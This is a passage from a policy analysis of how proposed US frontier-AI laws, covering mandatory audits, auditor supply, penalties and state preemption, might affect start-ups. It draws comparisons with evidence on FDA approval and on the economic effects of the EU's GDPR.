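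Even a fixed fee leaves an IVO dependent on its clients. If it has three that each pay $20 million a year, losing one costs it a third of its income, and there may be only five or six possible clients in the country. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Utah legislators are struggling with the same question for their own audit proposal. The simplest solution is for the government to assign the auditors and pay them from a fund that the developers finance. The bill already has the Under Secretary collect fees from large developers to pay for registration, so this would not be a big change.

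### Whether scarce auditors would keep new firms out

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and the richest companies could hire most of them first. Critics could reasonably fear that a challenger with a model and enough money still wouldn't find an auditor. The bill would let that challenger release its model anyway, because it never makes an audit a condition of release. Finding a licensed auditor is also a problem only for very large developers, which can pay whatever auditors charge.

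Their deadline depends partly on the supply of auditors, since it falls no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. But one auditor with room for one client would be enough to start that year for everyone. A company that entered the top tier after the year ended would have 90 days to find an IVO, even if all of them were fully booked.

The middle tier is in a more difficult position. Suppose the yearly audit costs $2 million. A laboratory that has only just become a large developer could probably pay that, since it is 0.6% of its average annual AI spending, or 1.8% if a shortage of auditors tripled the price. But if the laboratory could not find an auditor for six months after its deadline, the maximum penalty would be about $180 million, more than half of its annual AI spending. A court would be unlikely to impose anything close to that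 on a company that had tried to find an auditor, but investors dislike such risks.

The bill would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs. The GAO would count the licensed organizations and assess their capacity, their independence and any barriers to starting one. This is a sensible idea, but it covers the wrong auditors, because laboratories in the middle tier would hire unlicensed ones, which the GAO would not have to examine. Those auditors would probably compete with the IVOs for the same specialists. The GAO also could not extend a deadline. A better bill would have the GAO study both kinds of auditor, including waiting times and prices by size of client, and would suspend penalties for any developer that could prove no qualified auditor would take it as a client.

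The objection is partly right because a shortage of auditors could hurt a handful of well-funded challengers, and the bill's yearly review might miss this. A shortage would not hurt ordinary start-ups, which need no auditor.

### Supporters, opponents and OpenAI

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. One of them, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, says it covers only a handful of companies and not "the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). He is right about start-ups, except that the rule on adapted models is unclear.

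The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favors mandatory audits, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases. It also wanted clearer audit provisions and for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, did not address costs in Saxena's article but said that both large AI developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits.

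Trade groups have been more cautious. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft, according to Hendrix. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill.

Most public opposition to the June draft was about state law. Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO criticized the draft's preemption clause. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", Roll Call reported. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze on state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

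OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. The FRONTIER Act includes the independent assessments and incident reporting that OpenAI asked Congress to require in September, and its preemption clause would partly establish the single national rule that the company said it preferred when it opposed SB 1047. OpenAI would almost certainly be in the top tier, so the bill would cost it more than a smaller challenger. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would want the opposite. Preemption is a more likely selfish motive. The amendments OpenAI requests in private would be better evidence of its motives than its public statements. A request for lower thresholds, or for minimum requirements copied from its own framework, would support the critics.

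### Who gains from preemption

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of laws the bill targets. California's law is already in force, so a court might ask whether its obligations are "new". The June draft was similarly unclear. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override state frontier laws, while DLA Piper thought it could.

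The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The July bill's preemption covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objected to the three-year version because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more strongly to preemption with no end date.

The bill also does not delay preemption, though most of the federal duties would start later. If it became law on 1 July 2027, large developers would not need a framework or an audit until July 2028. If the first IVO got its license in March 2028, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire one. For a year, a large developer might have neither a state nor a federal framework to follow. This gap is the bill's clearest benefit to the largest companies, and Congress could remove it by keeping each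 state rule in force until its federal replacement took effect.

CCIA claims much larger benefits. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. If the government collects roughly 17 cents in tax on each extra dollar of output, $561 billion over ten years implies about $330 billion of extra output a year, or around 1% of the economy, which is a large effect to attribute to state laws. The estimate is also of almost no use for judging the FRONTIER Act, because it covers state AI laws in general and the bill would preempt only a narrow group of them.

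CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument, that inconsistent state rules cost small businesses most and may lead some to withdraw their services from certain states. The fixed-cost problem grows with each state that adds its own rules. If complying with each of 20 state laws cost $50,000, the total of $1 million would be 10% of revenue for a company with $10 million in revenue, but only 0.01% for a company with $10 billion.

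But the bill would leave in place most of the state laws that burden small firms. Schruers's example was online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the data they may keep to do it. The FRONTIER Act expressly leaves states free to protect minors, and to apply consumer protection, privacy and civil rights law to companies that use AI. The frontier laws it would preempt put their main duties on large developers, which in California means those with more than $500 million in revenue, and a typical start-up never trains a model large enough to be covered. The savings would therefore go mainly to the largest developers.

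Small developers would get one benefit from the preemption clause. It protects anyone who builds an AI model of any size, so no state could later extend catastrophic-risk audits to a company with 20 employees.

### The November revision and the new Congress

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning it would override state laws that protect the public less than the federal one but keep those that protect it more. She has not released the full text. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

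Floor preemption would end the year without rules if the final text lets stronger state laws stand until the federal duties begin. Large developers would lose most of what they hoped to gain, since they would still have to follow the strictest states' laws. Small developers would lose something too, because a state could extend its audits to them, call its law more protective, and perhaps keep it. Trahan could prevent that by letting states add duties only for developers above the federal thresholds.

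Someone would also have to decide which laws are stronger. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and the federal bill gives them 72 hours, but a state law with a slower deadline might cover more kinds of incidents. A court could compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and companies would not know which until somebody sued. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve only direct conflicts. That would leave fewer disputes, but Congress would first have to agree on strong protections.

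The elections favor Trahan's version in the House. Democrats will have at least 259 seats there and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Lieu, now in the House leadership, would reject a bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling. Three other members announced a competing plan on the day Trahan published her summary (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

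Enacting a law will be harder than passing a bill in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans if every member voted. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 called for preempting burdensome state laws and opposed a new federal body to write AI rules (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Trahan's revision offers less preemption and keeps a new rule-writing official, so the president would have little reason to sign it unless the summer's breaches have changed his mind.

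Preemption without safety rules is also unlikely to pass. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package ready for a House vote in December, which would leave very little time before this Congress ends. At a panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

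A deal is still possible because each side wants something the other can give. Republicans could accept audits and incident reports in exchange for a ceiling on state rules in those two areas, with an end date that would force Congress to review the results. Large developers would get their single rulebook for a few years, and start-ups would keep their exemption. Democrats may be the hardest to persuade, since they were in the minority when Trahan accepted a ceiling in July and will now control both chambers.

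## FDA approval of drugs and medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines medical products before the public can buy them and can keep them off the market, as the American AI Security Act would have the NSA do for AI. Economists have decades of FDA records to study, so they know much more about how its reviews affect small firms than anyone knows about AI reviews.

In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing only its flavor, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar approval system for AI. Congress responded with a 1938 law that made companies submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe one. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the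 period to 180 days and also required trials of effectiveness.

Supporters of AI review see the poisonings as a warning, because AI developers also decide for themselves what to test. Opponents can use the same history to argue that reviews could get longer. The FDA's review period tripled from 60 to 180 days in 24 years, and the American AI Security Act would also start with a maximum of 60 days.

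The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their facilities. A Class II device usually has to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and a Class III device generally needs clinical evidence and full approval. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites average costs of $24 million for the Class II process and $75 million for Class III, and a ten-month delay for Class II. These figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young firms, which may have had an interest in reporting high costs.

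### The first device in a new category

Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2016) found that the first high-risk device in a new category spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in review than later ones, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports Stern's estimate that the extra wait costs $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million needed to bring a high-risk device to market.

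Small firms were less likely to pioneer devices. According to Fierce Biotech, private companies with revenue below $500 million (California's threshold for a large AI developer) made 14% of follow-on devices but only 7% of novel ones. Slow reviews may not be the main reason, because clinical trials are expensive however fast the FDA works. Small firms made up 36.4% to 54.5% of first entrants in drugs, compared with 6.9% to 17.2% in devices, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. Drugs need approval too, so approval alone can't explain why small firms so rarely pioneer devices.

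Stern blames the delays on uncertainty about what evidence the FDA wanted. New technology had little to do with them. Implantable defibrillators had been on the market for more than a decade when the FDA began giving some modified versions a new product code in 1998, yet those versions still took longer to approve. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device. The agency's growing experience may explain some of that improvement, but the size of the drop suggests that clear criteria help a lot. The White House, by contrast, has kept its AI review framework unpublished.

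### Why familiar companies get faster answers

Large drug companies tend to get quicker decisions than small ones. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, cites a study of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, in which firms with more employees, more research and more applications had shorter reviews. Under Stigler's theory, this would be a sign of capture. Carpenter shows mathematically that an agency that favors no firm could produce the same result.

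In Carpenter's model, the agency watches harm accumulate during a drug's trials:

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

X(t) is the harm observed by time t, μ is the drug's true rate of harm, and σ measures how noisy the evidence is. The random term z(t) has mean zero and variance t. If the agency estimates μ by dividing the observed harm by the time, its typical error is σ/√t, so it must wait four times as long to halve the error. Approving a dangerous drug would damage the agency's reputation and be hard to undo. The agency therefore waits until the benefit of approval outweighs both that risk and the value of learning more.

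An agency that has reviewed a company's earlier products starts reviewing a new one with less uncertainty. If that experience reduces uncertainty as much as six months of trial data would, the company can expect an answer about six months sooner. Carpenter finds that familiarity can help even a company with a below-average reputation for safety, because the agency knows what to expect from it. Waiting also costs a start-up more, relative to its assets, than it costs an established company.

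The same thing could easily happen with AI. Federal testers have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, so even honest officials might clear those companies' models faster than a newcomer's. A new laboratory could narrow the gap by letting CAISI test its early models. The Senate's CAISI bill would make that easier than Obernolte's bill would.

In a larger study, *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,080 new drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. Later drugs for a disease waited longer for approval than earlier ones. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's place in the order was associated with a wait 3.6 months longer. Differences between diseases seemed to explain this pattern better than differences between firms, which counts against the idea that firms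 had captured the agency. The paper's explanation is that patients press the FDA hard for a first treatment, and the pressure eases once they have one.

This protection doesn't always favor large companies, since small ones are often the first to enter a drug market, but it does delay competition. An agency reviewing AI models could behave similarly if hospitals or power companies urgently wanted the first model with some new ability and had little interest in a cheaper rival six months later.

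### What happened when the FDA eased its rules

The FDA sometimes moves a whole type of device into a less strictly regulated class, which gives researchers something close to an experiment. Rogers studied 12 types that the agency moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and 56 that it moved from Class II to Class I, comparing them with similar types whose class did not change. The groups had followed similar trends before the moves, and companies could not easily predict the timing.

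| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up at least 140% | Up 62%, but not statistically significant against the closest comparison group |
| New firms | Up 600% in device submissions | Up 72% in patent data |
| Prices of procedures using the devices | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm | No clear change, possibly more hospitalizations | Hospitalizations down 61% to 71% |

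The 600% increase is from a low base. The rate would rise from one new firm per device type every ten years to about seven, which adds roughly seven firms a year across all 12 types.

Inexperienced firms still had the largest proportional gains. The quarter of firms with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their device submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced quarter. The inexperienced firms started from a lower base, which inflates their percentage. Rogers also checked 20 new makers of spinal implants and found that only one was a subsidiary, so most of the new names were real entrants. Established companies benefited too. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* summarizes an earlier version of the study, in which new entrants accounted for only about 30% of the additional devices.

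The estimates have also changed. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reported 1,000% more new manufacturers and procedure prices about 35% lower after devices moved from Class III to Class II. The 2025 version finds no clear change in prices after those moves. The general finding that lighter review brings in new firms has been more consistent than the exact numbers.

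Fewer people were seriously harmed after devices moved to Class I, where makers no longer needed FDA clearance. Rogers thinks lawsuits were the main reason. Clearance had given companies a legal defense, and without that defense they had more to lose from an unsafe product. Safety improved most at large companies, while small ones could escape some of the cost of lawsuits through bankruptcy. Safety did not measurably change when the FDA eased rules in 2015 for devices that had never had this defense, which supports his explanation.

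The evidence on riskier devices is less reassuring. Rogers's preferred estimate suggests that hospitalizations rose after devices moved from Class III to Class II, though the result was not statistically significant. Fiedler described the findings on harm in an earlier version of the study as having "mixed signs". The FDA chose to reclassify device types that were relatively safe for their class, so the study can't be used to predict the effect of relaxing the rules for a randomly chosen device.

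For AI, lawsuits would be a weaker substitute for review. A developer can't pay victims more than it owns, and an AI catastrophe could bankrupt even a large developer. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, because insurers would then have a reason to check the firms' safety. This could work for ordinary AI accidents, but insurers may find catastrophic risks very hard to price.

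Rogers also estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II tends to improve safety only once the type has existed for about 30 years, or 63 years for a move from Class II to Class I. Frontier models are much newer than that, so his study is much better evidence for relaxing rules as a technology matures than for having none at the start. It also suggests that regulators relax rules too slowly, since more than 80% of Class III device types are already over 30 years old and reclassifying soft contact lenses took nearly a decade.

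Grennan and Town (2018) view strict testing more favorably. They compared American and European device rules and could not distinguish the American level of testing from the level that would maximize total benefit to buyers and sellers. They also found that Europe could gain from more testing. Rogers notes that they studied high-risk heart devices, while many of the devices in his study were routine products such as ventilator tubing. An AI model that might help someone build a weapon is more like the heart devices.

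### Help for small firms

The FDA reviews products from companies of every size, but it offers small ones lower fees and advice. A company with fewer than 500 employees can generally get the fee waived for its first drug application. Device makers with sales of up to $100 million pay reduced fees, and those with sales of up to $30 million pay no fee for their first high-risk application. The agency also meets with applicants before they submit a product.

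Fee relief probably makes little difference by itself. The standard fee for a high-risk device is just over $500,000, less than 1% of the $75 million that companies in the survey reported spending. The rest pays for trials, staff and time spent waiting. An AI law that waived the review fee but left small laboratories to pay for all their own tests would have the same weakness.

The evidence for lighter device classes is stronger, as Rogers's results show. The FDA must also consider the "least burdensome" way to evaluate a device, as *Ensuring Patient Safety and Benefit in Use of Medical Devices* explains. Both kinds of relief depend on the product, so a company keeps them as it grows. An AI law could give a short review to any model that closely resembled one already on the market, whoever made it.

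Small firms can do well even under strict approval rules. Of the 53 new drugs that the FDA approved in 2020, 36 came from small or mid-sized companies, meaning those outside the industry's top 26, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *The Pharma Pulse* (2021). Large drug companies got more than half of their late-stage products from outside in 2018 and 2019, so many small firms may survive by selling or licensing their work to them. Such deals keep new ideas coming but do little to challenge the leading companies, and the same would be true if AI start-ups sold their models to OpenAI or Google.

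Fees can also make a regulator dependent on the companies it regulates. The AI Now Institute, which studied the FDA as a possible model for AI regulation, cites an estimate that company fees fund 65% of the agency's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with industry every five years and reports back on how it used them. AI Now thinks this weakens the agency and gives companies leverage. Waiving fees for small firms would make the FDA even more dependent on large ones. Carpenter and colleagues found that the 1992 drug-fee law did not change early entrants' advantage, but they did not test every way fees might buy influence. If general taxes paid for AI reviewers, Congress could help small firms without making the regulator more dependent on large ones.

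### Proposals to approve AI models

*Certified Safe* borrows more from the approval of aircraft than of drugs. Under its plan, a developer would need permission before training any model above a high computing threshold. It would have to describe the model, predict how its abilities would develop, and show that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. While training continued under supervision, the regulator would list requirements for the model, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would set conditions for its release and later monitoring.

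Because the process starts before training, it could have covered the internal prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, which a review before release would have missed. Developers would also know what they had to prove while they were still building the model, and Stern's findings suggest that this would save time. But the regulator would draw up a separate list of requirements with each developer, and companies that had been through the process before would negotiate better. Publishing standard requirements would reduce that advantage.

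*Certified Safe* protects small entrants mainly by requiring approval only for models above a computing threshold. The most capable models cost more than $100 million to train when the proposal appeared, so ordinary start-ups would have nothing to submit. The paper concedes that the threshold may still capture safe models, and it lists the burden on American innovation among its five main challenges. It recommends research on both problems before approval begins. That is sensible, but a new competitor just above the threshold would need more definite protection.

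AI Now is more concerned with making a regulator strong enough to confront the largest companies. It thinks the FDA's real power comes from controlling entry to the market. It is skeptical of computing thresholds because the one in the 2023 federal order excluded every system then in use, and because a system's risks depend on where people use it. Congress could instead classify systems by risk, or give different duties to the companies that build, adapt and sell them.

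Classifying systems by risk would revive much of the start-up objection, since small companies sell AI for hiring, lending and medicine. Dividing duties along the supply chain could spare these companies if the company that built the underlying model did most of the testing. AI Now also wants Congress to define any new agency's powers explicitly, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Clear definitions would also help small developers, who can least afford years of litigation over ambiguous terms.

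### Where the comparison fails

A drug keeps the same formula after approval, but developers often change AI models. The FDA has faced a milder version of this problem with medical software, and since 2022 federal law has let it approve a plan for future changes together with the device. Gottheimer could borrow that idea for his bill's rule on substantial modifications.

AI tests are also less settled than clinical trials. Drug researchers can give a medicine to some patients and not to others, then compare how many recover. There is no agreed set of experiments that would prove a frontier model safe, and *Certified Safe* treats both the list of requirements and the design of reliable tests as unsolved problems. Regulators reviewing AI models would therefore have a lot of discretion at first. Almost every developer, like a company with the first device in a new category, would lack clear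 guidance on what evidence to submit.

Software also becomes obsolete much faster. According to Smith School of Business, the extra wait for a first device takes up 16% to 21% of its expected time alone on the market. A 60-day review would take up a similar share, 16%, of the life of an AI model that sold for a year. But a review as long as the FDA's 28 months for a new high-risk device would outlast the model's useful life.

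The most important difference between FDA approval and the AI bills is who has to comply. A start-up with a new heart valve needs the same approval as the largest device maker, while most of the AI bills exempt companies that don't train very large models. The FDA's effects on small firms are therefore weak evidence of how those bills would affect ordinary AI start-ups.

Rogers found no correlation between a firm's size and its experience with the FDA, so a well-funded company can still be new to regulation. A new frontier AI laboratory that had raised $2 billion but never submitted a model for testing could face some of the same difficulties as a small device maker. An exemption based on revenue might not cover it for long. Published test criteria and a place near the front of the review queue would help it more, and neither would require reviewers to accept a more dangerous model.

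## The EU's data protection law (GDPR)

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organizations collect, store and use personal data about people in the European Union. The EU enacted it in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to firms in the EU and to foreign firms that offer goods or services to people there. According to slides by the economist Jiménez Hernández, it affects more than 20 million firms and has no minimum firm size. FDA approval also covers small firms, but GDPR reaches almost every industry, and all firms had to comply from the same day. Economists have therefore studied it more than any other technology rule to learn how costs differ between small and large firms.

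Under GDPR, a firm may have to appoint a data protection officer, keep records of how it uses data, report breaches, and respond to people who ask to see or delete their data. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater. The maximum is therefore €20 million for any firm with revenue below €500 million, so a company with €10 million in revenue could in theory be fined twice its annual revenue, compared with a limit of 4% for Google.

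GDPR could favor large firms because some of its costs are fixed, business customers may see large suppliers as legally safer, or regulators enforce it unevenly. An exemption for small firms removes their legal costs, but customers can still ask them for the same assurances they ask of large suppliers.

### What compliance cost

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) uses a large cloud-computing provider's records to compare EU firms with American firms in the same industries that had used the cloud about as much before GDPR. In the second year after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing, relative to the American firms.

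They then estimated how much more expensive data must have become to explain this change. They accounted for cloud prices, each firm's earlier mix of data and computing, and the trend in the same industry in the United States, and attributed the rest of the increase to GDPR. On average, the law raised the cost of data by 22.4%. The increase was 28.6% for the smallest fifth of firms and fell steadily with size to about 14% for the largest fifth.

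Data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by much less: 0.62% for software firms, 0.16% for services and 0.08% for manufacturing. If total costs rose in proportion to data costs, they rose by roughly 0.8% for the smallest software firms and 0.4% for the largest. For a small firm with $10 million in costs, that gap is a disadvantage of about $40,000, which is unlikely to close the business.

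These estimates count only costs that grow with the amount of data. They leave out fixed costs such as the data protection officer and the lawyer's first review, which matter most to the start-up objection. The sample excludes multinationals and firms that were not yet using the provider's services well before GDPR began, so the estimates cannot show how many companies never started. About 15% of the individual firms' estimates were negative, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to noise. The averages by firm size are more reliable than any single firm's figure.

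Estimates of total compliance costs come from surveys, some by consultancies. Demirer and colleagues cite figures of $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for the largest. At those costs, a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 3.4% of it on compliance, and a company with $50 billion would spend 0.14%. But $1.7 million can't be typical of small firms, because if all 20 million affected firms had spent that much, the total would have been $34 trillion, about twice the EU's annual output. The surveys probably reached firms with unusually large compliance projects.

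*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared firms with different exposure to EU markets before and after 2018. It found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% but their sales did not fall, which suggests that the firms paid more to operate but kept their customers.

An earlier version of their study found much larger effects. Profits fell by an average of 8% and sales by 2% at companies selling to EU markets, according to The Living Library's *The GDPR effect*. The best-known comparison by firm size also comes from that version. Tech Monitor reported that profits fell by about 12% at small IT firms and 4.6% at large ones. The published figure for all technology firms is lower than the earlier figure for large ones, so the earlier percentages are probably too high. Small firms may still have lost more than large ones, which Frey and Presidente attribute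 in a VoxEU column to large companies having more money and technical staff for compliance. Facebook reportedly hired some 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers in response to GDPR.

Frey told Tech Monitor that GDPR had benefited bigger technology companies at the expense of smaller ones. His figures support a weaker claim, because the large firms' profits fell too. That drop doesn't fit Salop and Scheffman's theory, in which the large firm gains, unless the small firms' weakness later brought the large ones more sales or higher prices.

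### Missing apps and missing investment

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47%.

In their model, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue, r, exceeds its development cost, C₀. GDPR raises the cost to C₁ and reduces revenue by Δ, so the developer now launches only if r − Δ > C₁. Suppose an app costs €5,000 to develop and is expected to earn €5,500. If compliance adds €400 to the cost and limits on targeted advertising reduce revenue by €300, the app would earn €5,200 and cost €5,400, so the developer drops it. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so they also drop some that would have become popular. The number of new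 apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps.

The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. GDPR applies to any developer that handles Europeans' data, so unaffected apps are hard to find, as Janßen and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study also omitted a key variable and probably overestimated how many apps left because of GDPR. They thought other factors might better explain the departures. For example, if Google had removed many neglected apps in the same months, the data would look much the same.

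Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. This is more direct evidence that GDPR mattered, and it may understate the effect because developers who had gone out of business could not answer. It suggests a smaller effect than the loss of a third of all apps, although the figures are not strictly comparable because one developer can own many apps. Large publishers also drop unpopular apps, so losing such apps doesn't necessarily mean that small companies were harmed.

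GDPR may also have discouraged investors. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared EU technology ventures with ventures in the United States and the rest of the world. INFORMS, which published the paper, says the data run to almost a year after GDPR. EU ventures made fewer deals and raised less money per deal. The effects were strongest for ventures that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers. Accounts differ on the size of the fall. DCI, which publicized an analysis by Wagman and Jia, reported 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal, while AdExchanger reported a 36% drop in investment.

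This study has a comparison group, the United States, but it could exaggerate the EU's loss if investors moved their money there. Suppose each region had 100 deals and GDPR caused 10 to move. The EU would then have 90 and the United States 110, a gap of 20, although the EU had lost only 10. The study also covers too short a period to show whether investment recovered.

In a follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found that after GDPR, American investors less often led groups of investors in EU ventures or invested in them alone. A lead investor usually examines the company and organizes the financing, so a start-up without one may find it harder to attract other investors.

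### Customers who chose large suppliers

Most websites use outside companies, or vendors, to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. GDPR made it risky to share visitors' data with a careless vendor, so companies had to examine their vendors' reliability closely, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025). A website could reduce its risk by using fewer vendors and choosing ones it trusted.

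For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg scanned more than 27,000 leading websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France. Within a week of GDPR taking effect, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. In social media, sites that chose between Facebook and a competitor in the same way kept Facebook 87.2% of the time.

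Google and Facebook account for the entire rise in concentration, and concentration among the other vendors fell by about 6%. Visitors who refused consent don't seem to have caused the rise, because concentration increased by 16.5% on sites without a consent tool and 19.8% on sites with one. Website owners apparently chose the large vendors, perhaps because they thought Google was legally safer or because it earned them more advertising money, though the scans don't show their reasons.

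Sites with a small share of European visitors dropped more vendors than sites whose visitors were mostly European. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because fines are based on worldwide revenue, so a site that earns little in Europe could still face a large one. Small vendors could therefore lose business far outside the EU.

Exempting small vendors would probably not have prevented these losses. Websites would still have been responsible for the data they shared with exempt vendors, and might have had even more reason to prefer vendors that had to follow the law.

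### Whether the concentration lasted

The table shows concentration on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of all firms' squared market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with many small firms scores close to zero. The figures come from Johnson and colleagues, who measured a vendor's share by the number of websites that used it.

| Market | Just before GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
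|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |

Most of the increase had disappeared by December, but advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before GDPR, after allowing for small differences in which sites the scans reached. Regulators had criticized advertising most, which may explain why websites stayed cautious there. The later figures are less reliable than those from the first week because Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before GDPR and no comparison group. Websites' use of vendors had also been growing by about 6% a year, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway.

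Web traffic shows a longer-lasting effect. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) found that less popular websites suffered more than popular ones. The resulting concentration was strongest three to nine months after GDPR took effect and was still present after 18 months. A study of 5,790 affected websites, *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), also finds that small sites are vulnerable, but the effect does not steadily increase or decrease with site size.

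Some evidence from apps points the other way. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large change in how apps in Britain's Google Play Store used outside tracking companies, and some small, specialized trackers had gained fairly high market shares. A review from April 2026, *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, concludes only that GDPR "may have inadvertently increased market concentration" in online advertising. The case for a lasting rise in concentration therefore depends on advertising and web traffic data that end in 2018 and 2019.

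### Late and uneven enforcement

National authorities enforce GDPR. In a 2020 survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 21 of 30 authorities said they did not have enough staff, money or technical resources. France issued the first GDPR penalties for websites' improper use of cookies two and a half years after the law took effect, when it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Websites had at first dropped vendors because they expected enforcement, and many may have brought them back when no fines came.

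Later fines reached firms of all sizes. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published fines worth more than €3 billion, including €1.2 billion from Meta and €746 million from Amazon. A quarter of the fines were below €2,000 and fell on small businesses. Regulators took most of the money from very large companies, and the typical small offender paid far less than the €20 million maximum. A cautious small firm could still have overspent on compliance because it could not have known in 2018 how lenient the authorities would be.

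Differences between countries' regulators might also have given some firms an advantage. In countries where firms considered the regulator strict, they cut their data storage by a further 6.3 percentage points in the second year, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out there being no difference. An American agency supervising a dozen frontier developers could enforce its rules much more evenly than 30 authorities responsible for millions of firms.

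### Pressure on exempt AI firms

Demirer told MIT Sloan that policymakers may want to base exemptions from privacy rules on firm size. Most American frontier AI bills already exempt small developers, so GDPR's direct costs, like the FDA's, are more relevant to a new laboratory just above the exemption threshold than to an ordinary start-up.

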